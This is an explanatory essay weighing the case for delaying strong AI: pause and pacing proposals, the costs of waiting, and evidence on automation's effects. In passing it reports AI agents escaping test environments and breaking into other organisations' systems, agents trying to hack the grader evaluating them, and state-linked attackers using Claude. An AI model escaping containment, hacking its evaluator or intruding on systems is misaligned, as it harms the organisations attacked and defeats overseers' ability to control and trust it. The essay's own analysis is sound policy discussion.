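# Arguments for and against delaying strong AI until safer methods exist

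## What a delay would be, and what it would wait for

Strong AI is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. It does not exist yet, but several companies are trying to build it. Some people think its development should wait until there are better ways to make it safe. They fear that it could escape human control, or give anyone who wants it the ability to make biological weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. Others reply that waiting would also harm people, that less careful developers may build strong AI first, or that nobody can prepare for a technology before encountering it.

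People with high hopes for AI often fear it too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and asked the industry to slow down. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, who thinks the odds that AI will kill all humans within a decade are above 10%, and Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who puts the risk at 70% if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. These are personal judgements that rest on different assumptions. The question of delay depends most on the catastrophe probability, which is the chance that launching strong AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity.

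### The basic terms

Strong AI here covers both artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which other writers keep separate. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, describes artificial general intelligence in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) as AI "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". Its *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Superintelligence may follow soon after artificial general intelligence, because an AI that equals the best human researchers could do AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic says AI has not reached that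 point and may never do so.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it is now far behind the frontier. Today's frontier models already beat skilled people at some parts of AI research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US think tank Institute for Progress, cites an experiment in which Anthropic's models clearly outperformed humans at speeding up the training of an AI model when both had the same amount of time. Frontier models are still some way from being as good as the best humans at nearly everything.

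Developers train a model by using software to adjust billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs score well on a large body of text and tasks. Because they do not write its behaviour directly, the model can learn something other than what they intended, and they may not notice. The safer methods that supporters of delay want to wait for include alignment, which is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. They also include ways to inspect a model's inner workings, test it for dangerous abilities and habits, and contain the damage if it fails.

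A delay is any deliberate postponement of strong AI. It can be a pause, in which work on more capable models stops for a time, or pacing, in which capabilities keep improving but more slowly, so that safety work can keep up.

### Calls for delay, 2023 to 2026

The first call for a delay to reach a wide public was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to check, while policymakers set up regulators, certification and liability for harm. The institute conceded in its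 FAQs that all this would take longer than six months. It mainly hoped that competing companies would use the pause to coordinate, but the leading laboratories went on training larger models.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, humans will go extinct. They want governments to halt the work worldwide. The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, from the same autumn, also asks for a prohibition, but one that could eventually be lifted.

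In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a joint statement, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The same summer, developers disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

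Amodei published his essay on 12 September, a few days after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about the race between the companies. He called on the industry to increase its models' capabilities more slowly and proposed measures ranging from outside evaluators inside each company to agreements between states. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed him within hours. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more guarded. He called the direction correct but said the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in the space of nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. However, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions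 emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

Governments were much less receptive. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026) reports that President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. He argued that limits on American AI would only help China. Vice President Vance instead said that companies building the most advanced models already had the power to prevent bad outcomes, and that anyone building Frankenstein should stop. His answer does not address the companies' main difficulty, which is that a firm that stops alone may lose its place to a rival.

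China's state-backed Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Beijing had grounds for suspicion, since Amodei also wanted tighter curbs on Chinese developers so that the United States would keep its lead. Yet The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* reports that on 14 September, the day of another hostile editorial, a Chinese standards body published a safety framework with a warning about recursive self-improvement and technology that may develop beyond human control. Trump denied that the danger was real, whereas China objected mainly to the terms and to who had set them.

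### Kinds of delay

People who favour or oppose "slowing AI" often mean different things by it. The 2023 signatories wanted work above a certain level of capability to stop. Amodei wants companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so, but he says this pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A company can also finish a model and withhold it, as Anthropic partly did earlier in 2026 when it limited the release of its Mythos model because of the cybersecurity threats the model posed.

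A company may combine these measures. Business Standard reports that in August OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed its scaling, the training of models with ever more computing power. OpenAI also said it had delayed parts of the development and release of a model named Astra while it strengthened safeguards. The delay was brief and involved only one company, but it shows that developers can slow down when they judge a particular danger to be close.

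When a delay applies matters as much as how severe it is. It can apply to development, which is training and improving a model, or to deployment, which is putting the model to use, usually by releasing it to customers. A company that withholds a release still has the model, and its staff can use it to build the next one. Fist and Khan observe in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* that companies already seem to use their best models internally for weeks to months before the public gets them. They warn that if progress speeds up, that interval could leave one company with far more capable AI than everyone else. Withholding a release keeps dangerous abilities away from malicious customers, but it offers little protection against a model that escapes control inside the laboratory, as the test agents did in the summer of 2026.

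A delay in development does not restrict systems that have already been released. The pause proposed in 2023 would have covered only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. Existing systems would have stayed on the market, and any benefits or harms from their use would have continued.

Delays also differ in how they end. People can estimate beforehand what would be lost during a delay of fixed length, but it may end before safer methods exist. The Statement on Superintelligence instead proposes a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. This ties the length of the delay to its purpose but leaves it unknown. The length would depend heavily on who judges whether the conditions hold and how much proof they demand. If the judges insist on a certainty that no researcher can supply,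 the delay will never end. The 2023 letter combines the two forms. It sets a minimum of six months, but also states that developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

Yudkowsky and Soares set no end date for their halt. A permanent delay would give up every benefit strong AI could bring, while a five-year delay would give up five years of those benefits. An objection that is decisive against a permanent ban may therefore carry little weight against a short pause. Other objections may apply mainly to a short pause, which could end before it achieves anything.

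Conditions can also determine when a delay begins. Fist and colleagues find the word "pacing" too vague to guide policy and suggest an if-then version. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, policy would push it to move people and computing power towards safety research or towards spreading existing AI. Until then nothing would slow down. The proposal has little downside if the danger never appears, but it depends on somebody noticing in time that a company has crossed a threshold.

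### Delay compared with what, and for whom

Altman said in September that AI progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be". This claim is meaningful only if we know how fast progress would otherwise be. Fist and colleagues similarly say that even a paced form of automated AI research might improve capabilities much faster than they improve today.

Whether pacing counts as a slowdown depends on the rate it is compared with. One common measure of AI capability is how long a human would need to do the software tasks that models can complete. Fist and colleagues put the doubling time of this task length at roughly seven months, or growth of about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose, for illustration, that automated research would cut the doubling time to two months, and that pacing held it at four. Task length would then grow eightfold in a year instead of 64-fold, which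 is drastically slower than without pacing but still much faster than the seven-month rate. One critic could therefore be right that pacing has held AI back, and another that AI is moving faster than ever.

Anyone who says that a policy delays strong AI by five years is assuming a date when it would have arrived without the policy. And if one company waits while a rival carries on, the company delays its own product, but the world may get strong AI almost as soon from someone else.

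Each side can also choose a baseline that settles the question in its favour. If an opponent of delay compares having strong AI today, working well, with having none at all, the comparison assumes the safety that is in dispute. A supporter who compares a reckless launch today with a safe launch later has assumed that waiting produces safety. The fair comparison is between launching now with existing methods and launching later with whatever methods would exist by then, and it should also count everything that happens in the years between.

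Those years would affect people differently, so any estimate of the harm from delay depends on whose losses it counts. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. For a patient in that position, even a short delay in medical progress is fatal, while a healthy twenty-year-old can wait a decade and still expect to benefit. People who are not yet born lose little or nothing from a later start, but a catastrophe could prevent them from ever existing, if that counts as a loss to them. Workers whose jobs strong AI would take over would keep them longer.

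### What is in dispute

Supporters and opponents of delay are divided by three questions, one of which is what would continue in the meantime. People would keep dying of diseases that strong AI might help cure, and the AI already in use would keep doing harm. The Future of Life Institute's own list of present harms includes discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers and the concentration of economic power. A pause on stronger models would not remove these harms, and the two sides disagree about whether it would make them worse.

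Amodei believes that delaying even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent the time on alignment. Whether a delay would help that much depends on how much safety research can achieve before the systems it is meant for exist, and on whether anyone would use the time for it.

The last question is whether society can prepare in advance. The 2023 signatories wanted to "give society a chance to adapt", and Amodei wants more time for public deliberation. Their critics answer that societies adapt their laws, institutions and habits to a technology by living with it, so a society that waits ten years for strong AI may be no better prepared than one that waits ten months.

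## The argument that waiting only adds costs

Some opponents of delay think the decision is easy. People are suffering now, strong AI could help them, and every month of waiting prolongs the suffering for no return. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Serious harms are going on now. Some are old, such as disease, and others come from automation already in use.
2. Strong AI would end or reduce these harms.
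3. Waiting yields nothing that makes up for the lost time.
4. So waiting has only costs.

If the first three statements are true, the fourth follows. Few people defend all of them in this form. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen comes closest. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He also believes that more technology can solve any material problem, a very general version of the second premise. In the remark about deceleration, he claims only that delay does some harm. The charge of murder goes further, because it makes little sense if the same delay also saves lives. Fortune (2023) replied the next day by asking about the lives that AI could end.

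Other advocates of speed make parts of this argument. PJ Media's *Free AI* (2026) quotes the author Alex Epstein, who says critics of AI "totally exaggerate the hazards and ignore all the ways we have of solving them". If he is right, a delay would achieve little. Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching* (2026) warns that a slowdown would delay diagnoses and keep useful tools from patients. Tristan Harris, a Center for Humane Technology podcast host who opposes the race to superintelligence, says accelerationists speak of an "invisible graveyard" of people whom faster progress would have saved. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* makes the opposite complaint, that AI's promoters picture the cures vividly while loss of control stays abstract.

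### Which harms strong AI would reduce

Few people dispute the first premise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the toll of disease, ageing and other tragedies at 170,000 deaths a day. Supporters of delay also agree that existing automation does harm, as the Future of Life Institute's list of present harms shows. The second premise is harder to defend, because these harms have different causes, and strong AI would probably end some, leave others unchanged and make others worse.

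Disease is the best example of a harm that strong AI would probably reduce. Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, doubts this, and argued on the Center for Humane Technology podcast that cancer research is not short of intelligence. By some estimates medical knowledge was doubling every 50 years in the 1950s and now doubles every 73 days, yet the number of new treatments approved has stayed flat. She adds that biology, unlike physics, has no basic laws from which an AI could work out a cure. Researchers need data from living bodies, and Martin Borch Jensen of Gordian Biotechnology told Transformer that AI will get stuck on questions that need data nobody can produce at scale. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* gives ageing as the extreme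 case, because researchers would have to follow many patients for decades to show that a treatment reduces mortality.

Javorsky's evidence comes from human researchers, and an AI that designs experiments better than any of them might need to run fewer. She also credits recent progress to small models built for one purpose rather than to general chatbots, but Townhall cites an OpenAI case study from September 2026 in which general-purpose frontier AI was already helping to discover antibiotics. Slow trials are harder to overcome, because even a very intelligent AI can't make patients age faster.

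However, a gap between strong AI and the cures does not by itself make waiting less harmful. If the cures come ten years after strong AI, delaying strong AI by two years also delays the cures by two years, and the people who die as a result are patients in years eleven and twelve rather than this year's patients. Waiting does less harm only if some of the slow work can go ahead without strong AI. For example, if researchers need ten years to collect the data and start today, strong AI might find the cure at the same date whether it arrives in year three or year five.

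Strong AI would do little to stop discrimination by existing software. An employer's screening program might wrongly reject older applicants, who cannot see why they failed, while the employer saves money. A stronger model could make the bias easier to detect, but it would not give anyone the right to inspect the program or require the employer to replace it. A law could do both. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that technologies develop towards whatever makes money, and that regulation can change this by rewarding some uses and punishing others. Such a law could help applicants next year, regardless of when strong AI arrives.

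Strong AI would probably worsen job loss, especially if it came quickly. The Bulwark's *We Can Choose Not to Let AI Destroy Us* argues that an economy could absorb the loss of many white-collar jobs over twenty years but might not cope if it took five or ten. A company saves money by replacing a tenth of its staff with AI, but if many companies do so at once, the dismissed workers stop buying what those companies sell.

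PJ Media answers that earlier forecasts of mass unemployment from automation proved wrong. Andreessen says comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology. Comparative advantage is the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. It gives a reason to think that people would still have work to sell, but not a reason to expect any particular wage. If an AI does a paralegal's work for a few dollars a day, a human paralegal cannot charge much more for it. Earlier machines also left most mental work to people, whereas strong AI by definition would not.

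The conclusion that waiting has only drawbacks is doubtful. If strong AI would make a harm worse, waiting has the benefit of postponing the increase. Anyone who cites the harms of automation to show that strong AI is urgent therefore needs to check that strong AI would not make those harms worse.

### What continues during a delay

Comparing strong AI with a world that makes no other progress would also exaggerate the harm of waiting. People would keep using existing models and finding new uses for them. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, the 80,000 Hours podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says she thinks today's models alone could still transform science and medicine. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, an AI professor with a mutation that puts her at very high risk of cancer likewise calls existing AI "formidable and underused". Her examples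 include AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and won its makers a Nobel Prize but has not yet revolutionised drug development.

Most of the examples in Townhall's column are existing tools. By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI, and it has since authorised a model that recognises heart attacks which the conventional criteria miss. The column also cites an estimate that wider use of AI could save US health care $200 billion to $360 billion a year. A delay of strong AI would leave these devices on the market, and much of the saving could still be made. The column's complaint that politicians treat every kind of AI alike supports confining a delay to frontier models more than it supports rejecting one.

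Medical AI has become harder to separate from frontier models, though. In 2023 Fortune could ask whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Scientists now use frontier models in their research, so slowing their development would also slow some of the science. Safeguards can slow research too. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026, it stopped the model from answering most basic questions about biology because it feared that people might use it to develop biological weapons. The Atlantic reports that this made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than weaker, earlier models. Anthropic described the restriction as temporary.

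Existing AI would also keep causing harm during a delay, since an employer could still install biased software or replace staff with a model already on sale. Governments would have to deal with these harms in other ways, and some people worry that talk of catastrophe distracts from that work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, replies that democracies discuss many problems at once, and that nobody asks campaigners to stop talking about climate change because it might distract from child labour.

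Some medical harm could be prevented without strong AI. A Townhall column reports that a quarter of hospital patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, suffered harm during a single month, and that reviewers judged 43% of it preventable. The column uses these figures to argue for AI, but hospitals could presumably have prevented that 43% with the means they already had. A country could fix such failures while developing strong AI as fast as possible, so they are not an argument for delay. But fixing them would make a delay less harmful, because strong AI would have fewer harms left to end.

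Opponents of delay sometimes count losses that cannot all occur in full, though a delay could cause some of each. PJ Media argues that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will carry on and spread their government's values. In that case strong AI still arrives, and so do many of the cures expected from it. If everyone slows down together, the cures come later but no rival pulls ahead.

### Pure cost and net cost

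The argument concludes that waiting is a pure cost, meaning that it brings losses and no gains. This conclusion depends on the word "nothing" in the argument's third premise. A delay that brings some gains but larger losses is a net cost.

The premise that waiting only adds costs is false if there is any chance of catastrophe. Suppose launching strong AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and no research will ever lower it. If the launch is delayed by a year, people who survive that year gain a year of life in the one case in ten where the launch kills everyone. This gain is small and would rarely justify a delay by itself.

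A larger gain would come from lowering the probability of disaster. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. All of this takes time, so a delay can make AI somewhat safer if developers use it well.

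In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a gold mine for alignment research. If he is right, the third premise was close to true in 2023 but is false today.

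Epstein's confidence that we already have ways to solve the hazards is hard to reconcile with the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026. Amodei says that in one of them, OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the grader that was evaluating them.

The claim that waiting is a net cost is much easier to defend than the claim that it only adds costs. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. Suppose, generously, that strong AI would prevent all of these deaths from its first day, and that a catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive. If a year's delay lowered the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, it would save 82 million lives on average, more than the 62 million lost by waiting. If it lowered the probability by half a point, it would save 41 million, so the delay would be a net cost but would still have a benefit.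 This count treats all deaths alike and leaves out future generations, and changing either assumption could change the result.

Bostrom makes one of the most careful arguments for moving fast, and he accepts that waiting can have benefits. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, only more slowly. He therefore objects to comparing strong AI with Russian roulette, whose players could decline and stay healthy. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Each day without surgery carries a small risk of death, and these risks add up, but a more skilful surgeon may become available if the patient waits. In his models, launching at once is mostly best when the starting risk from AI is low, while a delay, typically of less than ten years, is usually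 best when that risk is higher.

Whether a delay does more harm than good depends on its length. If waiting had no benefits, even a week's delay would be wrong. But researchers will probably make the easiest safety improvements first, while people go on dying at about the same rate, so the first six months of a delay could do more good than harm even if the sixth year would not.

### The claim that delay costs nothing

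Some supporters of delay make the opposite mistake and talk as if waiting had no downside. People could keep the AI they already have, but they would miss any benefits that stronger AI would have brought in the meantime. Other supporters rely on doubts like Javorsky's, arguing that if superintelligence cannot cure cancer, nobody will die because it was slowed down.

We could expect no loss from delaying strong AI only if we were certain that it would not bring any treatment forward. According to Harris, cancer kills almost 10 million people a year. If there is even a 10% chance that delaying strong AI by a year would delay a cure by a year, the expected loss is about a million lives. Javorsky's arguments are reasons to lower that estimate, but not to zero. Bostrom notes that humanity also faces other dangers in the meantime, such as new biological weapons, which a well-aligned superintelligence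 could help counter.

Javorsky's stronger argument is about money. She told the Center for Humane Technology that spending on superintelligence and its infrastructure would exceed $540 billion in 2026, while the US National Cancer Institute spends $7.2 billion a year. Venture funding for biotechnology is at a ten-year low. If the AI race draws money away from medical research, then both racing and delaying harm patients. But a delay would not automatically send that money to cancer research, since investors who left AI could put it anywhere.

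Supporters of delay can admit that waiting does harm and still want to wait. Bengio thinks it may be worthwhile to "find the cure for cancer a bit later" in order to control the risks, although some patients will die in the meantime. The professor who wrote in The Atlantic could be one of them. She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon but is certain that it will contribute to a cure, and says she would cheer for stronger systems if a cure were their only result. She still hopes for delays because she thinks AI's other effects are coming too fast for anyone to make sure they are good.

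## How the good and bad uses of automation are weighed

Supporters and opponents of delay both cite automation's effects so far. Some point to safer roads and faster programmers, others to fewer jobs and cheaper cyberattacks. Comparing these effects requires a balance, meaning the total benefit of a set of uses minus the total harm, measured against what would have happened without those uses. The result depends on several choices, and even an accurate balance for present AI does not settle whether to delay stronger AI.

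### Drawing up a balance

Anyone deciding whether to delay strong AI should weigh only the uses of automation that a delay would change. Self-driving taxis already on the road count when weighing present automation, but not in this decision, because a pause on frontier models would not remove them. A single use can also have both benefits and harms. A coding assistant may save an employer a salary and put a junior programmer out of work. The employer's saving is then largely the programmer's lost wage, so society as a whole is richer only if the programmer goes on to do something else useful.

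The baseline for judging a use of automation is what would have happened without it, which is usually some alternative. A self-driving taxi prevents more injuries if its passenger would otherwise have driven home drunk than if she would have taken the train.

The result also depends on the unit of measurement. A count of lives leaves out both a $1 million gain to shareholders and a $1 million loss to dismissed clerks. The two cancel if measured in money, but probably not if measured in welfare, because a dollar usually matters more to someone with less money.

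It is often hard to tell how much of a change AI caused. If employers hire fewer clerks in a year when interest rates are high and AI is spreading, either could be the cause. A randomised trial can separate the causes. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed trials in which a random subset of 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company got an AI assistant that suggested code as they typed. Those developers completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly lie between 6% and 46%. But nobody can run such a trial on a whole economy, and by the time these results came out, many programmers had moved on to much more capable tools.

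### Road safety

Self-driving taxis offer some of the best evidence of a benefit. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its crash record for 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It compares this record with police reports of crashes by human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its cars had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers. That is 95% fewer, or 55 fewer such crashes over the whole distance. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, a difference of 841 crashes.

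The company did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal regulators require, so other researchers can repeat it. Police never hear about many crashes between human drivers. The company corrects for this when it counts injuries of any kind but not when it counts serious ones, so the 95% figure may be slightly too low. On the other hand, the human figures leave out motorways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The results may not apply to snowy rural roads.

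They are also weak evidence about deaths. US roads average roughly one death every 80 million miles, so human drivers would have caused only three or four over the same distance. A good record also can't rule out a fault in the software that every car shares. Such a fault could cause many crashes on the same day, whereas human drivers rarely all make the same mistake at once.

The comparison leaves out taxi drivers who lose work, but the safety benefit is large and well measured. Software that only drives cars has already delivered this benefit, so the benefit doesn't show that the world needs strong AI soon.

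### Missing jobs

Harm to workers is harder to measure. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers calculated that if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, the US would now have about 33.4 million such jobs instead of 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. They say that employers never hired these workers, rather than laying them off.

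The size of the shortfall depends on the baseline. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, less than half of the 1.5 million-job shortfall. The rest is jobs that would exist if the old growth had continued, but that growth might have slowed without AI. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

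Their figures on entry-level jobs are better evidence that AI is involved. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed across the broader economy. High interest rates affect all employers, so they cannot easily explain a difference between industries, though they might explain part of it if the industries that use the most AI, such as software, also depend most on borrowed money.

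New jobs are easier to overlook than lost ones. According to Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs*, standard statistics do not reliably capture work that new technologies create. White-collar employment in the US fell while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, but these figures do not show how many of those jobs AI helped create.

In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect that the US could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They also estimate that about 11 million workers in declining occupations may have to find a different kind of work, and that only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the two lowest-paid fifths of jobs, while about 60% of the growing employment could be in the two best-paid fifths.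 In a count of jobs, a newly hired hospital manager offsets a dismissed cashier. Weighing the effect on welfare would require knowing whether the cashier can ever get such a job, and how she lives until then.

### More code and slightly more software

Programmers have used AI more heavily than almost anyone else, so the benefits of automating mental work should be visible among them first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

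Output did double, from 21 pull requests a month for the average active developer in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Not all of this was due to AI, since other things changed at the company over the same months. The researchers therefore compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same over that period. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46%. Some stricter methods gave increases of only 14% to 18%, although the researchers think these miss part of an effect that grows with practice. They also checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, and found that the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

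The extra code strained the people who review it. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. The company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before, which suggests that quality did not collapse, but a slow build-up of poorly understood code might not show up in that figure for years. The study also did not measure the value of the added code. Its setting was favourable, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. In the company's older code, the gain was small and statistically uncertain. He and colleagues regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

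Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, come closer to measuring what customers receive. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of AI coding tool, including agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits, which are saved sets of related changes, rose by 180%, but their releases, the finished versions people can install, rose by only 30%.

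The study also covers four large app marketplaces. New apps became more common in most of them, but total use of new apps did not rise. A growing share of apps had almost no users, and the data don't show whether these apps are bad or people need more time to discover them. The study doesn't cover most software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be largest.

People who write more code still need someone to review it, fix it and decide whether to release it. Demirer and colleagues describe this with the elasticity of substitution, a number that shows how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for inputs that are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and very large for inputs that replace each other freely. They estimate it at 0.25 for AI's output and the human effort that follows. In a simple version with one stage and equal weights,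 output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the amount of code, H is human effort and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%, because human effort has become the bottleneck.

This is a reason to discount impressive figures about how much code AI writes, but not to expect little from strong AI, which by definition could also review the code and decide what to release. The company that He and colleagues studied had already begun to hand its reviews to AI. If humans are no longer the bottleneck, the benefits could grow much faster than these studies suggest, and so could the number of people whose work is no longer needed.

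### Automation that creates other work

Economists distinguish two effects of automation on the demand for labour. Machines displace people from the tasks they take over, but they also lower costs, and the savings can pay for more of the same product or for other things that people make. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it is just good enough to replace workers but lowers costs very little. Self-checkout tills and automated phone menus are common examples.

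Suppose an insurer employs 1,000 clerks at $50,000 a year each. Replacing them with software that costs $48,000 per clerk would save the company $2 million, while the clerks would lose $50 million in pay. Premiums would barely change, so customers would have little extra to spend at other businesses that might hire the clerks. If the software cost $5,000 per clerk, the company would save $45 million. It could cut premiums and sell more insurance, and its customers would have more to spend on restaurants, repairs or childcare. The clerks would lose just as much at first, but would have a better chance of finding other work.

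People also gain when a technology creates new kinds of work, as computers did with programming. The new jobs tend to come later than the job losses and go to different people. According to the subtitle of the Burning Glass report, AI is reducing entry-level opportunities in office careers while opening new routes between jobs "for those who can reach them".

It is not yet clear what kind of automation present AI is, but the coding studies suggest that some of it could be the so-so kind. If a company stops hiring junior programmers because its staff now write several times as much code, but it releases only slightly more software, it has removed jobs for a modest gain. Neither study shows that companies did this. At the firm in He and colleagues' study, spending on the main AI tool had reached $856 per developer a month by April 2026. That is much less than a programmer's salary, so the savings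 may be large where AI does replace someone.

The distinction also affects what governments can do for displaced workers. Irwin and Brown cite Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, who wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services rather than rely on cash payments. Highly productive automation could fund this, but so-so automation would displace just as many workers while generating little money to employ them.

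Strong AI would probably be very productive, so the worry that automation brings only small savings would mostly disappear. The worry about wages would remain, because strong AI could do nearly all mental work cheaply. People might still prefer a human nurse or priest, but there could be too few such jobs to employ everyone at a good wage.

### Attack and defence

Some people use AI to do harm. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. By Anthropic's estimate the model did 80% to 90% of the work, although the attackers got into only a few of their targets. This shows that criminals and spies can use frontier models for serious attacks, but it doesn't show how much damage AI does in a year. A laboratory can report only the misuse it detects in its own models. It usually can't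 measure the victims' losses or know what the attackers would have done with older tools.

The ability to find flaws in software makes a model both dangerous and useful, because people need to find flaws whether they want to break into a program or repair it. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious and previously unknown flaws in widely shared code, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

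Later models find flaws that earlier ones miss. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave nine of its models the code of programs containing 21 known bugs, without saying what was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of this improvement may come from memory, since the newest models recognised most of the older bugs by description. But on the nine bugs that no model recognised, the three found zero, one and five, so the newest model was still clearly better. The tests also found 316 other bugs in old versions of the programs. Maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, and Anthropic was reporting the rest.

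Attackers need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. But defenders often have better access to the code, AI developers can give them a new model before anyone else gets it, and one repair can protect every user who installs it. However, publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. A large software company that updates its products overnight may come out ahead when AI gets better at finding bugs, while a hospital with old scanners that it cannot update is likely to be worse off with each new model. The balance of attack and defence therefore depends on how quickly people make and install repairs as well as on what AI can do.

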